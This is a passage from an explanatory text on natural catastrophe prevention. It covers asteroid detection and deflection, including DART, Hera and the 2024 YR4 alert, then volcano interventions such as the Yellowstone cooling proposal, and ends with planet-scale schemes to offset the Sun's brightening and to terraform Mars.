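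Based on these figures, space settlement may be more useful as protection against the collapse of civilisation than against human extinction. A supereruption is far more likely than human extinction from natural causes, and nobody knows whether industrial civilisation would survive one, or whether survivors on Earth could rebuild it without help.

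## Preventing asteroid and comet impacts

Prevention at source has advanced further against impacts than against any other natural hazard on the list, because astronomers can compute an asteroid's path decades ahead and a tiny push at the right time can make it miss Earth. NASA has already moved one asteroid. To deflect a threatening object, someone first has to find it, work out its orbit and estimate its mass. Governments then have to choose a way to move it and send a spacecraft early enough for the push to work.

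### Finding and weighing asteroids

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software picks out points of light that move against the stars. Astronomers can calculate a rough orbit from a few positions, but they need positions spread over weeks or years to calculate it precisely enough to show whether the asteroid could hit Earth.

The search is most complete for the largest asteroids, which are the easiest to see. The figures below are approximate because the number of undiscovered objects can only be estimated.

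| Near-Earth asteroids | Estimated number | Share found by about 2025 | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 km | A handful | Almost certainly all | Mass extinction, perhaps including humans |
| Over 1 km | About 900 | About 95% | Disputed; possibly worldwide famine |
| Over 140 m | About 25,000 | A little under half | Destruction across a region |
| Over 50 m | About 230,000 | Less than a tenth | Destruction of a city |

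In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. Two new telescopes should speed up the search. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in 2025. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find ones that reflect little light. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA of a recent asteroid alert, gives September 2027 as its earliest launch date. Astronomers expect the two telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys can.

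An asteroid's mass is harder to determine than its orbit. Brightness is a poor guide to size, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Size is also a poor guide to mass, because some asteroids are solid rock and others are full of gaps. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid 2024 YR4 at 60 metres across, give or take 7, but *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) still had to cover any mass between 51,000 and 711,000 tonnes. The same spacecraft would change the asteroid's speed 14 times as much at the lowest of these masses as at the highest. A government with enough time would therefore send a probe to look at the asteroid before trying to move it.

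### How small a push is enough

Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on course to hit Earth will miss if it arrives several minutes early or late. The most efficient way to change its arrival time is to change the asteroid's speed along its orbit years in advance.

On a nearly circular orbit, raising an asteroid's speed v by a small amount Δv enlarges the orbit by a fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun grows by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δv/v. It falls further behind schedule on every lap, and after a time t it trails its old position by about

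displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t

Suppose the aim is to move an asteroid by one Earth radius, or 6,371 km. Ten years, or 316 million seconds, before the impact, this takes

Δv ≈ 6,371,000 m ÷ (3 × 316,000,000 s) ≈ 0.0067 m/s, or about 0.7 cm/s

Deflecting an asteroid one year before impact requires changing its velocity by about 7 cm/s. The danger zone is slightly wider than Earth because Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in. For 2024 YR4, it extended about 8,200 km from Earth's centre.

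The rule is only approximate. Barbee and colleagues did a full calculation for 2024 YR4 when it still seemed possible that the asteroid would hit the Moon in December 2032. Shifting it by 2,628 km, the full width of the danger zone around the Moon, would have required a velocity change of 0.22 cm/s in November 2028, when the asteroid passes closest to the Sun, or 310 cm/s fifty days before the impact. The rule gives about 0.7 cm/s and 20 cm/s for those dates. It overestimates the first because a push is unusually effective near the Sun, where the asteroid moves fastest, and underestimates the second because a late push leaves no time for the delay to build up over successive orbits.

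### Impactors, gravity tractors and nuclear explosives

A *kinetic impactor* is a spacecraft that hits the asteroid at high speed. The change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = β × m × u ÷ M

where m is the mass of the spacecraft, u its speed relative to the asteroid and M the asteroid's mass. The factor β allows for debris, which flies back out of the crater and pushes the asteroid the other way, like exhaust from a rocket. With no debris, β is 1. If the debris carries as much momentum as the spacecraft, β is 2 and the push doubles. Kinetic impactors can usually only slow an asteroid down, because to speed it up, a heavy spacecraft would have to catch up with it from behind, which takes more energy than current rockets can supply.

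The *gravity tractor*, which the astronauts Edward Lu and Stanley Love proposed in 2005 but nobody has tried, would move an asteroid without touching it. A heavy spacecraft would hover beside the asteroid for years, with its engines angled outwards so that the exhaust missed the surface, and the gravity between the two would slowly pull the asteroid along. A 20-tonne spacecraft 150 metres from the asteroid's centre would change the asteroid's speed by about 0.19 cm/s a year. At that rate, a little under two years of hovering would be enough to move the asteroid by one Earth radius over 20 years. The method is gentle enough to use on a loose pile of rubble, and controllers could adjust the pull during the mission.

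Nuclear explosives would deliver the largest push. Barbee and colleagues studied detonating a device some distance above the asteroid's surface. Its radiation would vaporise a thin layer of rock, and the asteroid would recoil as the vapour shot into space. Controllers could adjust the push during the mission by changing the height of the explosion, and could either speed the asteroid up or slow it down. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, so governments would need to agree on an exception or break the treaties in an emergency.

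Pushing an asteroid too hard, with either an impactor or an explosive, could break it into large pieces that still hit Earth. As a rough guide, Barbee and colleagues keep the speed change below a tenth of the asteroid's escape speed, the speed at which loose material leaves it for good. Engineers can instead try to shatter the asteroid into pieces no more than 10 metres across and scatter them widely, which takes a speed change of at least ten times the escape speed. A typical 60-metre asteroid has an escape speed of 3.4 cm/s, so a deflection should stay under 0.34 cm/s and a deliberate break-up should exceed 34 cm/s. By the rule above, a change of 0.34 cm/s takes 20 years to move an asteroid by one Earth radius. Several small pushes could shorten that time but would require more launches.

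### DART and Hera

NASA tested a kinetic impactor, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), on 26 September 2022. The spacecraft, which had a mass of about 580 kg, steered itself for the last few hours and hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.14 km/s. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. NASA chose the pair because neither threatened Earth and the result would be easy to measure. The two regularly pass in front of each other as seen from Earth, which slightly dims their combined light, so telescopes could time the orbit before and after the impact.

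Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. The impact shortened this by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The spacecraft struck nearly head-on, which slowed Dimorphos and moved it into a smaller, faster orbit. The impact also changed the pair's path around the Sun very slightly.

*The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) concluded that escaping debris gave Dimorphos significantly more momentum than the DART spacecraft did. The exact value of β, the ratio of the total momentum transferred to the momentum the spacecraft carried, was uncertain because it depends on the mass of Dimorphos. A widely cited estimate of 3.6 assumed that Dimorphos was 2.4 times as dense as water. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, avoided that assumption by simulating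 the debris until the results matched photographs from the Hubble telescope and a small companion spacecraft. They found a β of 2.13, which implies that Dimorphos is only about 1.4 times as dense as water. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) suggests instead that estimates of its density may need to be raised.

This uncertainty also matters for deflecting the next asteroid. In one representative simulation by Song and colleagues, debris moving faster than 1 metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push. Planners would have to predict how much fast debris an impact would produce, and they could not infer this from the brightness of a plume. Debris can also push an asteroid partly sideways. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) estimates that boulders ejected southward tilted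 the orbit of Dimorphos by up to about 0.85 degrees.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. Scientists had disagreed over whether DART's impact would leave a crater on Dimorphos, reshape it or hardly change it. According to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), one face is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid itself, while the boulder fields elsewhere look much as they did in DART's last pictures. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair. Hera's controllers will have to allow for these boulders as they bring the spacecraft closer.

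*Ejecta fate and deposition* predicted that falling debris had covered all of Dimorphos to an average depth of 2 metres, so the unchanged boulder fields are unexpected. Closer pictures may still show a layer of fine material between the boulders. The paper's model reproduces the observed push only if the surface is extremely weak, with a strength below 100 pascals, roughly the pressure under a centimetre of water.

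According to Song and colleagues' figures, DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 0.29 cm/s, or 4% of its escape speed. That is well under the one-tenth guideline, and the asteroid stayed in one piece. The table gives estimates, based on that result, of how many DART-sized impacts would move an asteroid by one Earth radius, assuming the density of Dimorphos and the same β throughout.

| Time before impact | Speed change needed | Impacts for a 150-metre asteroid | Impacts for a 1-km asteroid |
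|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7 cm/s | 23, and it would probably break up | About 6,700 |
| 10 years | 0.67 cm/s | 3 | About 670 |
| 25 years | 0.27 cm/s | 1 | About 270 |
| 50 years | 0.13 cm/s | 1 | About 130 |

DART therefore demonstrated a defence against asteroids that could destroy a region, given a decade or more of warning, but the method is still far from able to stop asteroids that could end civilisation. At DART's speed, a 100-tonne impactor would have about 170 times DART's momentum, so four could deflect a 1-km asteroid with ten years' notice. SpaceX designed Starship to lift about 100 tonnes into Earth orbit, so the rocket intended for settlers might also help with prevention. A 10-km object would require a thousand times as many impactors, which leaves nuclear explosives as the only plausible method.

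### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

The most serious asteroid alert in two decades began on 27 December 2024, when a survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4. It had passed Earth two days earlier, after approaching from the daytime sky, where telescopes on the ground could not see it. Within days, computer systems in the United States and Europe calculated a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. An asteroid of its size could devastate a city. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

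The estimated chance of impact rose for seven weeks, reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% within a week. Such a rise and sudden fall is normal for an asteroid that will pass close to Earth. At first, the range of places where it might be in December 2032 was enormous, and Earth took up a tiny part of it. As new observations narrowed the range, Earth took up a growing share, until the range no longer included Earth. In mid-January, one of the analysts, Davide Farnocchia, had estimated a 70% chance that the impact probability would rise above 1%.

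That threshold triggers international warnings. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a possible impact. The United Nations then notified its member states, the first time an asteroid had met its criteria for doing so, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *near earth asteroids*. Space agencies also have a joint body for planning deflections, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, whose threshold is an impact chance above 1% and a size above 50 metres. It met in late January but judged in February that recommending a mission was premature. NASA also preferred to wait until the asteroid faded from view that spring, when the estimate would be as good as it could get.

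Waiting proved right, and little time would have been lost. But this depended on the asteroid staying visible long enough. By February it was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it, and bright moonlight stopped observations for about a week. If the risk had still been unresolved in spring, ground-based telescopes could not have observed the asteroid again until 2028, four years before the possible impact. Borzych reports one expert's view that the giant radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have shown early on that the asteroid was not a threat.

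The worldwide tracking effort also relied on very few people. Wildfires in January closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which hosts the agency's orbit-computing centre, and Farnocchia continued the calculations from his home in Idaho. European teams were making independent calculations, so the warning system would not have failed completely without him.

After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4, its estimated chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 rose to about 4%. In February 2026, the Webb telescope observed the asteroid in the faintest sighting of a near-Earth object ever made. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) found that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and cannot hit Earth in the next hundred years. They also calculated that a 10-metre asteroid on the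 same orbit would have faded from the view of ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Rubin and NEO Surveyor will find many more small objects, so astronomers can expect more alerts that they cannot quickly resolve.

### Comets, short warning and loose rubble

This defence is weakest against long-period comets. They spend most of their time far beyond the planets, where no survey can detect them, and many have passed the Sun only once in recorded history. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed about 140,000 km from Mars in October 2014. A similar comet on course for Earth would leave less than two years to build, launch and deliver a deflection mission. The factor of three in the rule would not help, because an incoming comet would not complete further orbits over which a delay could build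 up. Comets make up a small part of the total impact risk, but they matter more for extinction risk now that astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids.

Several years of warning may not be enough for an asteroid, either. Barbee and colleagues looked for missions to keep 2024 YR4 from hitting the Moon, more than seven years before the possible impact, and concluded that deflection was impractical. The best launch date for a probe to study the asteroid was in late 2028. If the asteroid had a mid-range mass, the push needed to move it across the full danger zone would exceed the one-tenth guideline from March 2029, a few months later. Breaking it up looked more feasible, with possible launches between 2029 and 2032, but nobody has tried this on an asteroid.

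When the warning is too short for any mission, people can still leave the area. Evacuation works for an asteroid of 50 or 100 metres because the damage is local, but it would not prevent the famine after a larger impact.

### Sagan and Ostro's deflection dilemma

In 1994, Carl Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro warned that any technology that could steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Impacts that could threaten civilisation are extremely rare, but near misses are much more common, so whoever controlled the technology would have more opportunities to cause a disaster than to prevent one. Given the record of twentieth-century governments, Sagan and Ostro thought deliberate misuse might be a greater danger than a natural impact. They supported surveys but argued against building deflection systems before astronomers had found an object that needed deflecting.

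For every asteroid over 420 metres that hits Earth, an estimated 35 pass as close as Apophis will in 2029.

One reply is that asteroids make poor weapons. Apophis will pass about 38,000 km from Earth's centre, so an attacker would have to shift its path by about five Earth radii to hit Earth, compared with one or two for a typical deflection. The attacker would also need far better aim than a defender, who only has to make the asteroid miss. Astronomers would probably notice the change of course, and other countries might have years to push the asteroid back. A government that could do this would already have nuclear missiles, which arrive in half an hour. An attacker might save some effort by steering an asteroid through a *keyhole*, a small region near Earth where gravity bends its path into an impact on a later visit, but would need even better aim to do so.

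This reply is convincing for governments with ordinary military aims but weaker for a group that wants to kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls a deliberate or accidental impact of this kind extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact, because the natural risk is so small.

The balance between protection and the risk of misuse depends on the size of the asteroid. Surveys have almost certainly found every near-Earth asteroid over 10 km, and none is on course to hit Earth this century. A system able to move such objects would therefore prevent almost nothing in that time, apart from a comet strike, and its misuse could be fatal to humanity. Deflection is more useful and less dangerous for objects of 50 to 300 metres, because most are still undiscovered and an attacker who diverted one could do little that nuclear weapons cannot already do. DART's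 method suits these smaller objects.

Even a well-intentioned deflection could endanger other countries. The astronaut Rusty Schweickart, a founder of the asteroid defence group B612 Foundation, has pointed out that a deflection moves the predicted point of impact across Earth's surface before moving it off the planet. If the mission failed halfway, the asteroid would strike a country that had not been in danger. Governments would have to decide beforehand who may accept that risk on behalf of others. During the 2024 YR4 alert, NASA left a specific map of the places at risk out of its notifications, partly because it would have drawn attention away from the much larger chance of a miss.

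Waiting for a threat, as Sagan and Ostro advised, also leaves less time to respond. DART took about five years from preliminary design to impact. If astronomers had remained unsure until 2028 whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, engineers would have had four years to build and fly a mission, and without DART they would have been using an untested method.

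## How far people can alter volcanoes and whole planets

People have moved an asteroid, but nobody has stopped magma from erupting. People have come closest at two volcanic lakes, where engineers removed the gas or water that had caused most of the deaths.

### Lake Nyos and Mount Kelud

Lake Nyos in Cameroon lies in a volcanic crater. Carbon dioxide from magma seeps into the deepest water and stays dissolved under the pressure of the water above. In 1986 the lake overturned, and gas bubbled out of the rising deep water. A cloud of carbon dioxide flowed downhill and suffocated about 1,700 people and 3,000 farm animals.

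The following year, scientists proposed letting the gas out slowly through vertical pipes. A pump starts the flow, then bubbles form in the rising water and make it light enough to keep rising by itself. The French engineer Michel Halbwachs and his colleagues first showed that this worked with a garden hose, then used wider pipes. According to *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023), both Nyos and a second Cameroonian lake, Monoun, were free of dangerous amounts of gas by 2018. Careless siphoning could have overturned a lake and released the gas all at once.

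Mount Kelud in Indonesia had a large lake in its crater. When the volcano erupted in 1919, the water rushed down the slopes as mudflows and killed more than 5,000 people. Engineers then dug tunnels through the crater wall to drain the lake, finishing in 1926. When the volcano next erupted, in 1951, the lake held 90% less water. The mudflows were smaller and did not travel as far, which probably saved many lives. But the 1951 eruption also blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater. A large lake collected again, and in 1966 mudflows killed 300 people.

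Interventions like these work only as long as somebody maintains them. Magma still feeds gas into the Cameroonian lakes. At Monoun, the pipes stopped in 2010 because too little gas was left to drive the flow, and carbon dioxide built up again until engineers installed a solar-powered pump in 2013, according to IEAGHG's *Degassing Volcanic Lakes* (2016). The pump needs little attention but still needs repairs.

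Other attempts to control volcanoes have had mixed results. On the Icelandic island of Heimaey in 1973, people slowed a lava flow by pumping seawater onto its front, but lava then broke out elsewhere along the flow. None of these projects changed the magma underground.

### What makes magma erupt

Magma rises because it is lighter than the rock around it, and it explodes because it contains dissolved gas, mostly water vapour and carbon dioxide. High pressure deep underground keeps the gas dissolved. As magma rises, the pressure falls and bubbles form, which make the magma lighter still, so it rises faster. Cooling can also produce bubbles, because the crystals that form take up little gas and the rest becomes more concentrated in the remaining liquid until some of it bubbles out.

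An eruption also needs enough liquid, because magma that is more than about half crystals is usually too stiff to flow. In *Why can’t we drill Yellowstone to stop eruptions and make power?*, Michael Poland describes two reservoirs under Yellowstone, in the north-western United States. The upper one lies 5 to 17 km down and appears to be only 5% to 15% molten. The lower one, 20 to 50 km down, is 2% to 5% molten. Poland, who runs the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory for the US Geological Survey (USGS), compares such a reservoir to a balloon full of mostly solid cement. A hole would not let the pressure out, because the wet patches barely connect.

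### The proposal to cool Yellowstone

In 2015 Brian Wilcox and three colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote a report on whether engineers could prevent a supereruption. The study was internal, and NASA published it only after Wilcox described it to the BBC in 2017, according to *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (Rossi, 2024).

In the design summarised by the magazine The New Atlantis, engineers would build a ring of 160 geothermal power stations around the volcano, each with a pair of wells up to 10 km deep that ended close to the magma but not in it. Water would go down one well at high pressure, draw heat from the rock and come up the other at about 350 °C to drive turbines. The World Economic Forum's *NASA has a plan to prevent the Yellowstone Supervolcano erupting* (2017) explains that wells approaching the magma chamber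 from below would keep some of the heat from reaching its top.

BBC Science Focus' *How to stop a volcano* reports that Yellowstone would have to be cooled by 35% to stop an imminent eruption. The 35% makes most sense as a share of the heat its magma gives off. Yellowstone leaks about 6 gigawatts (GW), or about two-thirds of that heat, according to *NASA Engineers Want to Save the World with Geothermal Electricity*. The total is therefore about 9 GW, of which about 3 GW builds up underground. Removing another 35% of the total, or slightly more than 3 GW, would stop the build-up but would not freeze the magma already there.

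Freezing the magma would take much longer. In a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, the JPL report estimated that the cooled zone would advance about a metre a year and that freezing would take less than 50,000 years. The crater left by Yellowstone's last supereruption is more than 70 km across, so at that rate, cooling from the edge would take at least 35,000 years to reach the centre. Engineers would also have to build a new, smaller ring of stations about every 50 years, for a total of at least 700 rings.

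A simple calculation gives a similar duration. The USGS describes the magma system as larger than 10,000 cubic kilometres, or 10¹³ cubic metres. Suppose that all of it is liquid, that a cubic metre has a mass of 2,500 kg, and that each kilogram gives off 300,000 joules as it freezes. Then

heat released = 10¹³ × 2,500 × 300,000 = 7.5 × 10²¹ joules

time = 7.5 × 10²¹ J ÷ 6 × 10⁹ W ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years

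This assumes that the power stations extract 6 GW on top of the natural leak and that no new heat arrives. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change in one assumption | Time at 6 GW |
|---|---|
| None | About 40,000 years |
| Only 10% of the reservoir is liquid | About 4,000 years |
| 3 GW of surplus heat keeps arriving | About 80,000 years |
| The frozen rock also has to cool by 100 °C | About 53,000 years |

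Even the shortest of these is longer than any government has lasted. Kelud's tunnels worked for 25 years before an eruption wrecked them.

Wilcox told Snopes that people would have to keep up the effort for thousands of years, and that it would have "essentially no effect" on an eruption due within a few human lifetimes. Scientists would also have to resolve unknowns identified in the report before anyone tried such a project.

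### Objections from the US Geological Survey

Poland's main scientific objection is that the scheme assumes no new heat arrives. He compares it to cooling a pot of boiling water with drops of cold water while the burner is on. *Monitoring a Supervolcano in Repose* supports him on this point, arguing that Yellowstone could release so much heat and carbon dioxide only if large amounts of fresh magma kept entering the crust beneath it. Engineers could still cool the volcano in principle by extracting heat faster than it arrives, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

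Cooling magma might also trigger the eruption it was meant to prevent, because gas can come out of solution when magma freezes or loses pressure. According to USGS's *Questions About Drilling at Yellowstone*, minerals would soon seal any hole drilled where temperatures and pressures are close to those of magma.

Cassidy and colleagues observe that geologists often dismiss drilling as useless and then warn that it could be disastrous. Both claims can be true if they refer to different projects. One hole would barely affect a reservoir of 10,000 cubic kilometres, while thousands of years of rapid cooling could change it a great deal, possibly for the worse.

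The JPL report put the initial cost at $3.46 billion and suggested that sales of electricity could pay for it. At the quoted price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the planned 3.5 GW would bring in about $3 billion a year. Poland told Rossi that estimates of this kind are always too low by a factor of about 100. If Poland is right, the first ring would cost about $350 billion, more than a century of electricity sales, and the next ring would be due after 50 years. He also thinks the stations would need far more water than the region has.

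The project would also be illegal, because the Geothermal Steam Act of 1970 bans geothermal plants in Yellowstone National Park, partly to protect its geysers. Without such protection, a geothermal plant that opened in 1958 at Wairakei in New Zealand destroyed 70 geysers and 240 hot springs (Hall, 2018, *Yellowstone Supervolcano Could Be an Energy Source. But Should It?*).

A bigger weakness for this argument is that Yellowstone is only one volcano. The USGS counts two supereruptions there in about 2.1 million years. At the global average of one every 17,000 years, the world would have had more than 120 in that time. If the future resembles the past, making Yellowstone permanently safe would prevent less than 2% of supereruptions. The USGS thinks the magma there may already be too crystalline to produce another one, in which case the project would prevent none.

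### Soil, dams and other ways to delay an eruption

Denkenberger and Blair surveyed 64 possible interventions against volcanic eruptions in 2018. These included changing the magma, letting it out gradually, strengthening the rock above it, disrupting an eruption's plume and provoking a smaller eruption before a large one could develop. They assessed 38 of the interventions and found that two looked most promising, both of which would press down on the magma with extra weight. They estimated that one year of building water dams above the magma chamber could delay an eruption by a century, while spreading soil over it would take 15 years to achieve the same delay. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

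The plan for Yellowstone is to spread a layer of soil about 25 cm deep. The soil would weigh roughly a billion tonnes but add only about 4 kilopascals of pressure, about as much as air pressure falls when a deep storm passes. A load this small can delay an eruption by a century only if magma pressure builds extremely slowly and steadily. If the pressure rises in sudden jumps about a thousand years apart, the same layer might lower the chance of an eruption in the near future by only about a tenth.

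Delaying an eruption could also make it worse, since more magma and gas could accumulate. In *Interventions that delay the eruption*, an online forum discussion of this problem, a co-author of the survey agrees that trying to prevent an eruption is risky and considers it safer to prepare emergency foods. Discover's *No, NASA Isn't Going to Drill to Stop Yellowstone from Erupting* likewise recommends preparing society to survive a large eruption.

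### Accidental drilling and the case for research

People have already drilled into magma by mistake. In 2005 a geothermal crew in Hawaii hit magma, which rose 8 metres up the well before it solidified. Other crews hit magma at Krafla in Iceland in 2009 and in Kenya in 2011. Cassidy and colleagues count five such cases, none of which caused an eruption, but warn that the magma bodies involved are probably far from typical.

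These five drillings prove little, partly because the sample is so small. Even if each drilling had a 45% chance of setting off an eruption, all five would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The crews also hit small magma bodies that their surveys had missed, whereas anyone trying to prevent an eruption would choose a large reservoir, perhaps one already close to erupting. Computer models suggest that drilling alone is unlikely to set off an eruption, but that rapid cooling could. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about a scientific borehole than about the JPL scheme.

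Cassidy and colleagues conclude that nobody should try to prevent a large eruption in the near future, but that the moral case for research is strong. A large eruption could threaten billions of lives, and crews looking for geothermal energy will drill into more magma whether or not anyone studies the consequences. Without research, a government facing an imminent eruption might try something drastic and untested. Cassidy and colleagues suggest experimenting on uninhabited volcanic islands, although many of these have rare wildlife. An international team also plans to drill into the Krafla magma again, this time deliberately, and install instruments there.

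Local people may not accept even scientific drilling. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area beside Naples, a research project set off a public argument about whether drilling could cause an eruption, and the authorities withdrew its licences. The public may also blame engineers for an eruption that follows their work on a volcano, even if it would have erupted anyway.

Some interventions could wait until after the eruption. Aircraft might spray a harmless substance into the stratosphere to make the sulfur droplets stick together and fall out sooner. This could shorten a volcanic winter wherever the volcano was, a great advantage because volcanologists don't know which volcanoes are capable of the largest eruptions. It might also concentrate acid rain in some places and change the climate abruptly. Nobody has shown that it would work at the necessary scale, but it addresses the loss of sunlight,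 which would cause most of the deaths, more directly than drilling does.

### Keeping Earth habitable as the Sun brightens

People have far more time to deal with the slow brightening of the Sun. The Sun's core contracts and heats up as it turns hydrogen into helium, which makes the Sun about 10% brighter every billion years. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) estimates that this will kill everything on Earth's surface in about a billion years. He thinks a future civilisation might find it easier to protect Earth than to move to another star.

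One way to offset a brighter Sun would be to move Earth farther from it. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so if the Sun became 10% brighter, Earth would receive the same amount of sunlight as today at √1.1, or about 1.05, times its present distance. That is only 7 million kilometres farther out, but moving a planet takes an enormous amount of energy.

Harry describes an earlier proposal by Donald Korycansky and colleagues to move Earth using the gravity of passing bodies. Future engineers would steer an icy object with a mass of 10¹⁹ kg past Earth about once every 6,000 years. Each pass would transfer a little orbital energy to Earth, which the object would regain when it passed Jupiter. After a million passes, Earth would be about as far from the Sun as Mars is now.

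The object would be more than 200 km across and pass only 3,600 km above the ground. If it hit Earth, it would destroy all life, at least down to bacteria. This is Sagan and Ostro's deflection dilemma on a far larger scale, because people would have to send a lethal object towards Earth a million times to avoid a gradual danger.

Harry suggests a stream of oxygen from Jupiter instead, too thin to do serious damage if it went off course. It would widen Earth's orbit by 20% over 100 million years. He gives the flow as 120,000 tonnes a second, but that seems to be a mistake, because his total of 0.31 times the mass of Earth requires about 1.2 million tonnes a second if the stream runs half the time. That is nearly six times the flow of the Amazon.

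A shade between Earth and the Sun would require much less material. To cancel a 10% rise in the Sun's brightness, it would have to block about 9% of sunlight. The shade could be placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the gravity of Earth and the Sun lets a spacecraft keep pace with Earth. It would need an area of at least 14 million square kilometres there, about the area of Antarctica.

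For the time when the Sun becomes a red giant, Harry goes further and proposes a shade that blocks all sunlight, with fusion plants on Jupiter supplying artificial light. He admits that if this shade failed, life on Earth would die within hours. His headline result, that Earth could stay habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years, is the energy in the giant planets' fusion fuel divided by the sunlight that Earth receives each year:

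4.9 × 10⁴⁰ J ÷ 5.4 × 10²⁴ J a year ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years

It is a limit set by fuel, and says nothing about whether any society could keep the machinery running.

His third option is to slow the Sun's ageing by removing gas from its surface. In his simulation, removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year keeps Earth in the habitable zone, the range of distances where liquid water can exist, for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Removing the gas would take about 1% of the Sun's energy output.

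None of these proposals breaks the laws of physics, but all require industry far beyond anything that exists. They are relevant here because advocates of settlement sometimes cite the Sun as a reason to leave Earth. With a billion years available, a civilisation could study the problem for a million years and still have 99.9% of the time left, so the Sun is a poor reason to hurry, whether people choose to leave or to move the planet.

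### How much air Mars needs

Plans to terraform Mars can be judged in the same way, by adding up the material and energy. Air pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre. To find the mass of air that Mars needs for a given pressure, multiply the pressure by the planet's surface area and divide by its gravity:

mass = pressure × area ÷ gravity

One millibar is 100 pascals, the surface of Mars covers 1.44 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and its gravity is 3.71 metres per second squared. So each millibar takes

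100 × 1.44 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3.71 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵ kg

Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, uses this rule to compare possible goals.

| Condition on Mars | Pressure | Mass of gas | Compared with today's air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.1 mbar | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ kg | 1 |
| After release of the accessible carbon dioxide | About 20 mbar | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ kg | 3 times |
| Body fluids no longer boil without a pressure suit | 62.7 mbar | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ kg | 10 times |
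| As much oxygen as on Earth | 210 mbar of oxygen | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ kg | 35 times |
| Pressure at sea level on Earth | 1,000 mbar | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ kg | 164 times |

The second row shows that melting the Martian ice caps to release their carbon dioxide, the most popular shortcut, would not warm the planet enough. Turyshev estimates that the accessible carbon dioxide would bring the atmospheric pressure to about 20 millibars and warm Mars by less than 10 °C, leaving its average temperature below −50 °C.

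Raising the air pressure on Mars to 62.7 millibars in a thousand years would take about 7,700 tonnes of new gas a second, which is about 27 times the mass of coal the world mines over the same time. People could then go outside without a pressure suit, but they would still need an oxygen supply. Making enough oxygen from water to match Earth would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules. Spread over a thousand years, that is an average of 380 terawatts, about 20 times the rate at which humanity uses energy now. Real equipment would need more because it wastes some energy. Mars would also need a second gas, such as nitrogen, to limit the risk of fire, and nobody has found enough there.

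Turyshev finds no credible way to give Mars an open, breathable atmosphere without centuries of planet-scale industry. His figures are for machines, so they don't rule out that living organisms might eventually make much of the oxygen, but plants would first need warmth and water.

### Warming Mars with particles

Warming Mars would take far less material than supplying it with air. The planet loses heat as infrared radiation, much of it at wavelengths that carbon dioxide does not absorb. Perfluorocarbons or similar gases could block those wavelengths, but *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (2024) calculates that they would require about 100 billion tonnes of fluorine, which is scarce on the Martian surface. The paper instead proposes artificial dust made of tiny metal rods. Natural Martian dust cools the surface by day because it blocks sunlight, but rods of the right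 length would let most sunlight in and trap outgoing heat.

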